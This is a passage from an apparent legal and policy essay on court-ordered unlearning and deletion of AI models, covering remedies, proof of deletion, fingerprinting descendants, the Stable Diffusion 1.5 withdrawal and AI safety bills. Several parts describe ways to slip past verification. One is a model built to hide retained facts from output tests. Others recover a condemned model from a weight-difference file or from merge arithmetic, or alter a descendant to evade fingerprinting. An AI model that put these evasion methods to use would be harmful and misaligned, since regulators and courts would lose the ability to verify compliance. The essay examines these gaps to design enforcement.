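Unlearned knowledge can also return without an attack. *CATA* (2026) found that when a developer handles removal requests one after another, later removals partly restore what earlier ones had suppressed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites research in which rounding a model's weights to save memory brought back supposedly unlearned knowledge. The lock company rounds its weights this way for its 5,000 door cameras, so a test on the master file would not show what the cameras contain.

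### What a court could accept

The right method depends on what the company did wrong:

| Wrong | Suitable remedy | Inadequate by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Possession: the company has no right to hold the data, or a copy of it in the weights | Erase the data, then retrain or rebuild the affected shards | An output filter |
| Disclosure: the model reveals private facts or recites a protected work | A filter, with unlearning as a second barrier | Retraining without a test of the outputs |
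| Unfair gain: the data made the product better or got it to market sooner | Retraining or dropping shards, with a suspension or payment for the head start | Approximate unlearning or a filter |

Approximate unlearning is weakest as a remedy for unfair gain. Researchers count it a success when a model forgets the chosen material and keeps the rest of its performance. The better the method works by that standard, the more the company keeps of what it gained unfairly. In the gym example, the company would announce that it had "unlearned" the members' photographs while selling locks that worked as well as before.

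For disclosure, Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to require reasonable steps from a developer rather than a perfect result. That standard seems right if the developer controls access to the model and can improve the filter when it fails. It is too lenient if the weights have already left the developer's control, or if a single failure would reveal something like a patient's diagnosis.

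Whatever the method, the company should state which records it removed and how it searched for near-copies. For retraining or sharding, it should also hand over the training records. Hutson and colleagues suggest that an auditor could repeat a SISA deletion and get the same weights every time. However, *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) reports that retrained models varied noticeably between runs, so the auditor and the company would have to fix the software, hardware and random choices beforehand, or agree on how much variation to accept.

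A claim of approximate unlearning needs more evidence, and naming the algorithm isn't enough. Ataee and Triantafillou tried 12 methods, and three left Llama 3.1 8B almost unchanged on the study's main measure, which tracks how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. Another changed the model, but made its score on a standard measure of text prediction roughly a hundred times worse for related material it was supposed to keep. A judge should therefore ask for tests of what else the model lost, since customers may depend on it.

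The tests should also use wording that the company did not train against. Yang and Yeung taught small language models invented facts, tried to make them forget some, and compared them with models that had never learned those facts. When a method trained against particular sentences, the researchers could still detect the knowledge by rephrasing the question after 77 to 87 per cent of the attempts to remove it.

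Even rephrased questions can fail to catch a company that cheats. Yang and Yeung built a model that still held the facts but lowered the scores of the forbidden answers, and it passed all their output tests in 12 of 45 trials. An independent examiner therefore needs access to the weights, and should repeat the tests after further training and on the compressed versions that customers use.

The best evidence that unlearning has worked is a comparison with a model retrained without the data, but a company that has a retrained model could use it instead. For a large language model, the court might accept a trial on smaller models trained with and without the data, although success at a small scale would not guarantee the same result on the full model. Sometimes nobody will be able to tell whether the data's influence is gone. When Yang and Yeung set their standard by what real retraining achieves,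 they could certify an unlearned model in only 15 of the 45 trials, and they reported the rest as uncertified.

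## Writing a deletion order and checking that it was obeyed

When a judge decides that unlearning is not enough and orders the model deleted, the company's engineers need to know which files to destroy. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" identifies which models are covered, but it doesn't specify where the copies are or what to do about customers' versions. A judge can address this by defining the models by their origin and attaching a list of known files. The judge should also decide before the deletion what will count as proof, because deleting the model destroys some of the best evidence.

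### Naming the files

The list should give each file's location and its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. An examiner can use the hash to confirm that the company is destroying the listed file rather than a decoy. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the list would miss a slightly altered copy. The order therefore also needs a general definition of what must be deleted, such as "every file from which anyone could run or restore the model".

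The word "restore" matters because a company can delete a model but keep a file that recreates it. For example, it could subtract the weights of a public model of the same shape from those of the model it was ordered to delete, and save only the differences. That file is useless by itself, but anyone who has it can recover the deleted model by adding the public weights back.

Merging creates a similar loophole. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) explain in *modelDNA*. If a merged model *M* lies halfway between the condemned model *A* and a lawful model *B*, then *M* = (*A* + *B*) / 2. A company that still has *M* and *B* can calculate *A* = 2*M* − *B* and recover the condemned model almost exactly. (Some methods discard part of each parent, which makes the recovery rougher.)

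| File | Why it matters | What the order should require |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | They are the model itself | Destroy every copy, including those on working servers |
| Checkpoints | A late one may work almost as well as the final model | Destroy those saved after the unlawful data entered training |
| Optimiser state | These running totals for each weight let training resume where it stopped | Destroy it with the checkpoint |
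| Compressed versions | They are small and easy to move | Destroy them, by remote update if they are in customers' devices |
| Backups | Cloud storage may keep old versions after a user deletes a file | Purge the old versions and get the host's written confirmation |
| Customers' copies | The company may not control them | End the licence, tell the customer to delete, and report the reply |

A checkpoint saved before the unlawful data entered training contains nothing learned from that data, and letting the company keep it could make a replacement model much cheaper. But developers often shuffle their data, and then even early checkpoints reflect some of the unlawful data. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told CyberScoop that AI systems are "not designed to be rolled back to certain points in time". The company should therefore have to prove from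 its training records that a checkpoint predates the unlawful data.

### How far the order should reach

A fine-tuned model is often nearly identical to its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir compared the weights of Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned model, with those of its parent, Llama 2, and found a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means that the two sets differ at most in overall size. If an order spared fine-tuned models, a company could evade it with a few hours of extra training. Customers would lose their fine-tuned versions under an order that covered them, but they could still use their own data to adapt a replacement.

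Distilled models and models trained on synthetic data are harder, because they need not share any weights with the old model. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* proposes a rule for them, based on the doctrine that keeps evidence from an illegal search out of American criminal trials. It has three steps:

1. A court rules that a developer infringed copyright by training the original model.
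2. The copyright owner shows that a later model is "principally derived" from the original.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer must prove otherwise. The developer can show that the model has an independent and lawful training history, or that retraining or verified unlearning has removed the taint.

A model counts as principally derived if its developer started from the original's weights, distilled the original or merged it with another model. A model trained on synthetic data also counts if a "material portion" of its data came from the original. The burden of proof moves to the developer, who holds the training records, much as US patent law makes a manufacturer prove that it did not use a patented process.

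The presumption would apply only after a court has found infringement, so it would not cover the FTC's settlements or Anthropic's settlement with authors, which include no such finding about a model. A regulator who wants the presumption to apply without that finding would have to write it into the order.

#### A successor with 1 per cent of its data from the old model

Suppose a company trains a successor on a trillion tokens, 1 per cent of which are outputs of the model it must delete. The FTC's wording would probably cover the successor, since the company developed it "in part", though indirectly, from the unlawful data.

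Under the proposed presumption, the answer depends on how the company used the 10 billion tokens. If it mixed them into ordinary web text and could easily have used other text instead, the successor is probably not principally derived from the old model. If it trained first on 990 billion tokens of ordinary text and then fine-tuned only on the 10 billion, the old model supplied 1 per cent of the total data but all of the fine-tuning data, which may have given the successor the skill that customers pay for. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* counts fine-tuning on synthetic data as principal derivation if it "imparts a core capability", and sets no percentage.

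A share of the total data is therefore a poor threshold. The order could instead require the company to disclose how much of the data at each stage of training came from the old model, and presume that a successor is covered if that share exceeds a tenth at any stage. A tenth is arbitrary, but the company could rebut the presumption by training small versions of the successor with and without the old model's outputs and showing that they perform equally well.

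The company may also have picked up the 1 per cent by accident, by collecting web pages that other people had written with the old model's help. A company with good records could show this, but small companies are less likely to have them, which is one reason to worry about the proposal. Another is that a strict rule of this kind could penalise valuable products that do not themselves infringe, as the law professor Mark Lemley warned in 2017. His warning seems right for accidental use on this scale, and destroying the successor would be out of proportion.

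### Choosing the proof

Nobody can prove that no copy of a model exists. Copying a file does not change the original, so the original holds no record of its copies. An examiner can rule out copies only in the places searched, and a search could miss a copy on a portable drive. The examiner can still establish that the company destroyed every file on the list, that its known systems hold no similar file, that its products now run on a different model, and that the logs record no unexplained copying.

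**Certification by an officer** shows that a named person has accepted the legal risk of making a false statement. The certificate can still be wrong, because the officer may lie or may not know what is on an engineer's laptop. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, Kogan and SCL Elections certified deletion while others still held the data or models. Clarifai's certificate also rests on the company's word. A certificate is more useful if it lists each file with its hash, the date and method of erasure, and the engineer who did the work. Those details give investigators something to check and make it riskier for an officer to sign carelessly.

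**An independent audit** shows what a qualified outsider found. The auditor should make an inventory before the deletion, because afterwards there is nothing to compare against. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* suggests a procedure for disputes over a model's ancestry that would also work here. The company first hands over a "Provenance Packet" containing hashed lists of its datasets, its data licences, a chart of which checkpoint came from which, and the scripts for rebuilding the model. If these documents do not settle the dispute, a neutral expert tests the model under seal and reports the findings without disclosing the weights. A court can draw conclusions against the company if it failed to preserve such records once it could foresee a lawsuit.

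A dishonest company could keep a copy of the model on a system the examiner doesn't know about. The examiner can reduce that risk by comparing the inventory with cloud bills, staff accounts and purchases of storage equipment. The company could also show the examiner one model and serve customers another. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, as a possible solution. A company could use one to prove that its service runs on the weights the examiner saw, but the computation is still too slow for large models.

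**Storage and access logs** record who opened, copied or erased a file, and when. Logs from a cloud host are better evidence than the company's own, because the company cannot easily edit them. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, so a download may stand out, but compression can make it less noticeable. Bin Adil and Aamir worked with a compressed model with about as many weights that took up 4.4 gigabytes, less than many films. Logs also miss any copy made before logging began or on a machine outside the system.

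**Cryptographic records of training** are better evidence of how the replacement model was trained than of whether the old one was deleted. During training, the company saves hashes of the weights at regular intervals and records details of the data and settings. An examiner can later rerun part of the training on trusted machines and check that it leads from one recorded snapshot to the next. If every step passes, the company did not start from the old weights. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that compliance should be verifiable during training because later repairs cannot undo an unlawful act, and these records are one way to verify it.

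The method still has large gaps. According to Reuel and colleagues, researchers have yet to deal fully with the randomness of training or make the checks efficient for the largest models. A 2023 protocol by Choi and colleagues for proving which data went into a model can miss small additions of harmful data, so it might also miss the 1 per cent of the successor's data that came from the old model. The protocol also requires the company to show the examiner its data, weights and code, and does not work for models whose training data nobody knows in advance. Even a perfect record of one training run would not reveal a second, unrecorded run.

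**Technical proofs of erasure** show that a particular device no longer holds the file. In one approach, the examiner fills a drive with random data, which nobody can compress, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. Suppose the drive holds 16 terabytes and the company has kept a 15-gigabyte model on it. About 0.09 per cent of the random data would not fit. If the examiner asks for 5,000 pieces, the chance of asking for at least one missing piece is 1 − (1 − 15/16,000)^5,000, or about 99 per cent. The examiner must disconnect the drive first, so that it cannot fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere.

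Destroying the encryption key is often an easier way to delete backups in the cloud. If the company encrypted every backup with a key that exists in only one place, erasing that key makes them all unreadable at once. But a dishonest company could keep a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the model, and proof that one drive was erased does not rule out a copy on another.

A detailed certificate, an audit and the cloud host's logs are probably enough in an ordinary commercial case, where one forgotten copy does little harm. No combination of these methods gives enough assurance for an order meant to contain a dangerous capability.

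### Recognising a descendant later

A hidden copy of a model becomes valuable when somebody uses it, but that use also gives investigators a chance to find it. To recognize the copy, they need to compare it with the original, so the examiner should record the original's distinguishing features before the company destroys it. A strictly worded order would forbid this record because it is derived from the model. The order should therefore exempt the record and let the examiner or the regulator keep it, not the company.

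#### Comparing weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads the weights at fixed positions in a model and stores a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of a seven-billion-weight model. It then compares the fingerprint with the weights at the same positions in a suspect model. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still closely resembles the one it was made from.

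If the examiner supplies a list of possible parents, the tool can also estimate how much each contributed to a merged model. For Monarch-7B, it estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 per cent, close to the 36, 34 and 30 per cent its maker had published. *SELF* (2025) uses other mathematical properties of the weights. It missed a merged model that contained only a tiny share of its parent, as did the other methods in the comparison.

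#### Comparing answers

If investigators cannot see a suspect model's weights, they can send it prompts and examine its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether the suspect's outputs agree with the parent model's more often than an unrelated model's would. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, much as scholars trace a manuscript's ancestry through errors that scribes copied. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, its test selects 40 on which the parent strongly favors a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom picks. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for 10.

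#### Detecting distillation

Comparing weights does not reveal a distilled model's teacher. One alternative is to watermark the teacher's text by using a secret key to influence its choice of words. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 student models on watermarked text and tested whether the students' own writing matched the teacher's key better than 999 decoy keys. This works only if the company used the watermark before the distillation. Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, but many older models have no watermark.

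*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no watermark. It measures how much better a suspect model predicts the teacher's text than an earlier version of the same model did. A large improvement suggests that the suspect trained on that text in between. The method picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven real models in the main test, but for none of them when the researchers used only the teacher's final answers and hid its step-by-step reasoning. The examiner should therefore save the old model's full reasoning as well as its answers.

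*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes another method, which needs the suspect model's weights but not the teacher's, so it could be useful after the teacher has been deleted.

#### Measured error rates

| Test | What investigators need from the suspect | Descendants found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
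| *SELF* | Weights | 97.9% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 87.8% | 1% |
| Chang and colleagues | Answers | 79% with the easiest watermark setting, 45% with the hardest | 0.1% |
| Rawat and colleagues, on experimental models | The probabilities it gives to words, and an earlier version | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 if the teacher was new to the test |

The studies used different models, so the table is not a ranking. The test that produced no false alarms in 107 comparisons may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the comparisons were independent, a test with a true rate of 2.8 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty.

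Older tests based on the models' answers did much worse on Zhang and colleagues' 770 pairs of models, finding 7 to 19 per cent of descendants at the same false-alarm rate. Much of the gap came from differences in how the models received their questions. When every model received plain text, the best older method found 81.6 per cent of descendants and the new one found 89.8 per cent.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is tolerable when investigators already suspect a particular model, but not when they search everywhere. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts about 2.9 million model repositories. Testing them all would produce about 29,000 false alarms, which would far outnumber the few real descendants. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their test as the only basis for enforcement. A match is a good reason to demand training records and inspect the weights, but it isn't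 enough on its own to justify another deletion order.

Someone could also try to hide a descendant by altering it. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool failed to match SOLAR-10.7B to its parent because SOLAR's developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. Zhang and colleagues did not test their method against a company that deliberately changes its model's answers.

Further training can hide distillation too. When Chang and colleagues trained watermarked students on other reasoning text, their test detected only 3 per cent of them, even with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Another test, which used the students' weights and the original distillation text, still detected 92 per cent. The order should therefore let the examiner inspect the weights of the company's later models as well as query them.

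None of these tests is likely to detect that the successor got 1 per cent of its data from the old model. Chang and colleagues did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the students' training examples carried the watermark. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after a student had trained on only 32 examples, but the student had trained on nothing else since the earlier version. When a small share of data from the old model is mixed with other data, investigators will have to rely on the company's records.

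### A worked checklist

A hypothetical mid-sized company sells a language model that drafts letters for insurers. Late in training, the company added claim files it had no right to use. It has one production model, thirty checkpoints and four customers' fine-tuned versions. Customers A and B use theirs on the company's servers. Customer C runs a copy on its own machines, and customer D has merged its version with a public model. The judge gives the company ninety days to comply with the deletion order, the same time the FTC gave Everalbum to delete its models.

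1. **Day 1: freeze.** The company stops using the model to train others, blocks downloads and preserves its logs.
2. **Day 10: inventory.** It gives an independent examiner the location and hash of every file, including compressed versions, optimiser state, backups and saved outputs. The examiner checks the list against cloud bills and the host's logs.
3. **Day 20: sort the checkpoints.** The company's records show that the claim files entered training after checkpoint 20. The examiner reruns the training from checkpoint 19 to checkpoint 20 to test the records. If they hold up, the company may keep the first twenty checkpoints and must destroy the last ten.
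4. **Day 30: record the old model.** The examiner makes a fingerprint of its weights, selects 40 test questions and saves several hundred answers with their full reasoning.
5. **Day 30: warn the customers.** The company tells all four when their versions will stop working and offers to adapt a replacement to their data.
6. **Day 45: disclose successors.** The company lists every model it has trained on the old model's outputs, with the share at each stage of training. The judge decides which ones the order covers.
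7. **Day 90: destroy.** The company erases the production model, its compressed versions, the last ten checkpoints with their optimiser state, the versions for customers A and B, and any successors the judge has included. It also destroys the encryption keys for the backups.
8. **Day 90: pursue the outside copies.** The company ends the licences of customers C and D and asks each for a signed certificate of deletion. Customer D's must cover the merged model, from which someone could recover the old one. The company reports any refusal, because the order may not bind a customer directly.
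9. **Day 100: certify.** The chief executive swears to the list of destroyed files and attaches the engineers' statements and the cloud host's confirmation.
10. **For three years: test.** Twice a year, the examiner puts the saved questions to the company's current models. A match leads to an inspection of the weights and training records.

If customer D never replies, the examiner should name it in the final report as a possible holder of the model. The examiner can confirm that the company destroyed the listed files and that a search of its known systems found no others, but should not certify that the model no longer exists.

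## Copies that a deletion order cannot reach

Customer D in the insurance example can ignore the request to delete its merged model, because the judge's order may bind only the developer. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits a US injunction to the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and others "in active concert or participation" with them. They are bound only if they have actual notice of the order.

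The rule protects people who have had no chance to defend themselves. In *Alemite Mfg. Corporation v. Staff* (1930), a federal appeals court wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out injunctions that would punish people who act independently. But anyone who knowingly helps a defendant break an injunction can be held in contempt. A friend who hears of the order and hides the model for the developer is therefore at risk, but a stranger who downloaded it a year earlier is not.

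Someone who downloaded a model's weights before a deletion order is in much the same position as the booksellers in a dispute over a Star Trek book. In December 1997 Carol Publishing shipped nearly 6,000 copies of *The Joy of Trek* to distributors and shops, and Paramount later won an injunction against the publisher. According to LexPlug's *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc*, the court held that the injunction did not bind sellers who had already bought their copies, even though they could return unsold ones.

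Wilf-Townsend applies the rule to Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A court could make Meta delete its own copy, but the order would not reach the millions of copies that other people hold or the tens of thousands of developers who have built software on them. Wilf-Townsend sees arguments both ways about whether to order deletion in such a case. Deletion might do little for the plaintiff, but letting a developer keep benefiting from a wrong that it made worse by spreading the model may be unfair.

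The second argument is stronger if the order is meant to take away the developer's gain, but the order must then bar the developer from using any copy, whatever its source. Otherwise Meta, for example, could delete Llama and download it again.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows what can happen when a developer withdraws an open-weight model, although no court was involved. The AI company Runway made this image generator in 2022, and Stability AI paid for the computing. The model was trained on data from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and their captions.

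In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. 404 Media (2024) reported that outside experts confirmed about a third of them. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering versions of the older Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images and that had no safeguards.

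The model stayed on its main page on the hosting site Hugging Face for another eight months. People downloaded it more than six million times in one month of 2024, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face did not answer directly when asked for the article why it still hosted the model.

Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024), and called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models". The IEEE Spectrum article suggests that questions asked for the article prompted the removal, and reports that Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself. Civitai, another hosting site, kept the model and hundreds of derivatives. It said it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would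 act only on evidence of misuse.

Other people soon put the model back on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers what it calls the "exact original hash-identical model", kept for purposes such as testing older software. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by a user called flishh, offers another copy with instructions for running it.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the model still had over three million monthly downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. Runway's page was gone by then, so these downloads presumably came from re-uploads. The figure is about half that for 2024, but the number of users may not have halved, since one program can download the same file many times.

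People also kept building on the model, mostly by making LoRAs, which are small add-on files that adapt a model to a style or subject. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai. According to *Customization under Fire* (2026), users uploaded 261 new LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to LibLib, another hosting site, in one month in mid-2025.

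Harmful models were part of this activity. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites up to May 2026 and found 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict, mainly sexual images and copyrighted characters. About a fifth, 4,812, were built on versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, which include 1.5. (The researchers counted copies on different sites separately.)

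The withdrawal ended Runway's own distribution of the model and may have reduced its use somewhat. But people who wanted to make abusive images could still get an identical file from the same website.

### Takedowns by hosting sites

Hugging Face could have done more than Runway, because a host can also remove other people's copies. It could automatically block any file with the same hash as the original, though this would miss altered copies, such as the rounded version that Comfy-Org's page also offers.

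A host's legal duty depends on what is wrong with the model. US copyright law protects hosts from liability if they promptly remove infringing material after a complaint, so a copyright owner can often get a file taken down without going to court. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* that no equally clear standard exists for models that are harmful in other ways.

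It is less certain that an injunction against a developer also binds the host. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* (2020), the publishers wanted an injunction to cover service providers that knew of it and held the publishers' works for the defendants. They argued that such providers were already acting in concert with the defendants. The judge reasoned that, if so, the extra wording was unnecessary, but did not decide whether they were. A host that keeps the developer's own page online after learning of an order is taking a risk. It has a better defence for hosting a stranger's re-upload, because the stranger is not acting with the developer.

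Takedowns on one site also have limited effect if other sites keep copies. CivArchive, an index of models from many sites, publishes no content policy or takedown procedure. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 of the harmful models they studied there, including 997 that Civitai had already banned. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and harmful models appeared on CivArchive in large numbers the next day.

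However, CivArchive relies mainly on Hugging Face to store its archived files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to only 424 Hugging Face accounts. Hugging Face could remove many of these files at once, but it would first have to find them. About 80 per cent of the repositories had no description or an empty one. The researchers recommend that hosts share the hashes of banned models.

Takedowns do relatively little harm to innocent users, since those who already have the file can keep using it, but new users lose access, including researchers who want to repeat an old experiment.

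### Licences, lawsuits and bans

Gagnon and colleagues explain that open-source licences generally do not let a developer withdraw the permission it gave when it published a model. Some licences end if the user breaks their terms, but not because the developer has changed its mind. In 2024 Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM 2 under an open-source licence, then deleted it because the company had not tested it for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not take back the licence.

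Gagnon and colleagues propose new licences that would let a developer, acting in good faith, require everyone to update a model or stop using it. This could work with businesses that check their licences, but it would have little effect on anyone else, because the systems that distribute the files have no "kill switch" and no reliable way to notify people who hold copies. Most of the burden would fall on law-abiding users, who would have to find a replacement, adapt it and repeat their testing.

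A copyright owner does not need the developer to revoke a license, because a developer cannot license rights it never had. If the weights contain an infringing copy of a novel, as the Munich court's reasoning suggests they can, the novelist could sue a company that uses a downloaded copy. Such lawsuits work best against commercial users, which are easy to find and have money to lose. Suing a company that hosts models can also cut off many people at once. Wang and colleagues found that one such company, Runware, let customers run 3,928 of the harmful models on its computers.

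A regulator has a harder task, because the FTC would normally have to show that the user itself did something unfair or deceptive, and it did not accuse Clarifai of that. A business that adopted the model in good faith also has a strong claim to leniency under Wilf-Townsend's test. A court could give it time to switch, or let it pay for continued use where money is an adequate remedy.

A ban on possession would cover every copy in the country, including those on home computers. Only a legislature could impose one, because a court has no "sovereign powers to declare conduct unlawful" (*Alemite Mfg. Corporation v. Staff*). Banning a model as popular as Stable Diffusion 1.5 would make offenders of large numbers of people who had obtained the file openly and used it harmlessly. Many would never hear of the ban, and the police could enforce it only by searching private computers.

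The IEEE Spectrum article suggests a narrower law against providing AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material. Even that could cover many general-purpose image generators, depending on how lawmakers defined "can". A ban limited to models deliberately adapted for abuse would affect far fewer innocent people. If the only problem with a model is that its developer used gym members' photographs without consent, a ban on possession would be grossly excessive.

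### Developers and hosts abroad

A court with authority over a company can order it to delete copies on foreign servers, because the order binds the company wherever it keeps its files. A foreign developer or host that does no business in the country can usually ignore such an order. South Korea could direct its order at Alipay, but an order like that is much easier to enforce if the company wants to keep doing business there.

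The plaintiff could sue in the host's country, but the law there may differ. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a German host might have to remove a model that had memorised a song. A British host might be able to keep the same model online if an English court extended Justice Smith's reasoning to it. The plaintiff may have more success pressuring the companies a foreign host depends on, such as its payment processor or cloud storage provider.

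### Publishing the weights before a court can act

These limits give a developer that expects a deletion order a reason to publish its weights first and then argue that deletion would be pointless. Neither Runway nor Microsoft appears to have had this in mind, but their experience suggests that the tactic could keep a model in circulation. In 2024 Gagnon and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how the FTC would treat a company that open-sourced a model it had been ordered to delete.

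Whether publishing pays depends on how judges respond. Suppose the lock company's model is worth $10 million while private and $2 million once rivals can use it too. The company thinks a judge is 90 per cent likely to order deletion.

| The company's choice | Average value to the company |
|---|---|
| Keep the model private | $1 million |
| Publish, if judges then refuse to order deletion because it seems futile | $2 million |
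| Publish, if judges are just as likely to make the company stop using the model | $200,000 |

If judges refuse to accept publication as an excuse for not deleting a model, they can remove much of the incentive to publish it. The company would lose its own use of the model even though other people kept their copies.

Courts can also penalise publication. A developer that publishes in breach of an order is in contempt, and any officer or host that knowingly helps may be too. Publishing before any order exists is not contempt, but a judge can treat it as evidence of bad faith when choosing a remedy. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, fifty times what Anthropic agreed to pay per work in its settlement.

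These threats have less effect on a company that is nearly bankrupt, or on a founder who believes that all models should be public. An early injunction works better in such cases because it can prevent the release. A request to bar a company only from publishing or transferring its weights during the case would be much narrower than the music publishers' failed request against Anthropic. The lock company could keep selling locks, and the plaintiff could show irreparable harm more easily because nobody can recall published weights.

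In an urgent case, a judge can issue a short restraining order before the company hears of the request, so that it has no time to upload the files. The main drawback is that a weak claim could delay a planned open release for months. Developers might also object that publishing weights is protected speech. The judge should therefore require some evidence that the claim is sound and that publication is likely, and set an early date to reconsider the order.

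## Deleting or withdrawing a model because it is dangerous

Most deletion orders so far have concerned how a company built its model. A regulator may also want to stop the use of a lawfully built model because of what it does or what people could do with it. The US government did this to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### The comparison with product recall

Christina Lee calls this use-based deletion. According to Kaminski's review in Jotwell, Lee traces it to consumer protection, which aims to keep a product off the market if it is likely to harm many people.

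A regulator who wants data-based deletion looks at training records, while one who wants use-based deletion has to show how the model behaves. As with a product recall, the regulator has to find a defect that appears repeatedly in normal or foreseeable use. One of the lock company's cameras opening a door to a stranger once would not show such a defect, but the cameras regularly mistaking brothers for each other would.

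Companies often recall products voluntarily or after some prompting from a regulator. The lock company might first warn landlords, then make the locks require a closer match, and only then disable the cameras and refund the buyers. Meanwhile, it could repair the model using the weights it kept.

Lee's main practical objection to deletion is that it can harm innocent businesses in the supply chain without stopping the one at fault. Suppose the locks work well in flats, but the airport's version admits the wrong people because of how the airport fine-tuned it. An order to destroy the lock company's model would leave landlords without locks, while the airport could keep using its own copy unless the order also covered that. The problem is worse for a large general-purpose model, because so many businesses build on it. Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or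 the potential harm very great, but thinks many cases will not meet that standard.

The objection is weaker when the danger lies in the weights. If anyone who had a model could use it to design a pandemic virus, the innocence of its other users would not make it safer. Those users would have a good claim to notice and perhaps to compensation, but not to continued use. Weights also differ from a recalled car, which endangers only the people near it, because a thief can copy them and run them anywhere. A regulator might therefore want the weights deleted even after every customer had lost access.

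### What safety laws let a government stop

Safety laws and bills mostly give governments power over the use or release of a model, and seldom over the existence of its weights.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. The developer can still have the weights after any of these measures. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, lists destruction among the corrective measures for a dangerous product. It is unclear whether that could mean destroying the weights or only the software that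 customers run.

Early drafts of SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, would have let a court order a developer to delete a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Later state bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, emphasize transparency more and liability less, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan,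 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Three more proposals were before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and does not mention a power to order deletion in any.

| Law or proposal | What the government could do | What this affects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Availability and use |
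| Early drafts of SB 1047 | Ask a court to order deletion | The weights |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Use |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse the approval a developer needs before release | Release |
| FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models | Release; the July version also covered development |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Test models before internal or external use, block release, issue emergency halts and limit how fast capabilities grow | Release, use inside the company and development |

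According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a government official suspend a model's development or deployment. The power to suspend development matters because a thief can steal an unreleased model, and a power that begins at release would come too late to prevent that. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to allowing intervention before release. Its emergency halts would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

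### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

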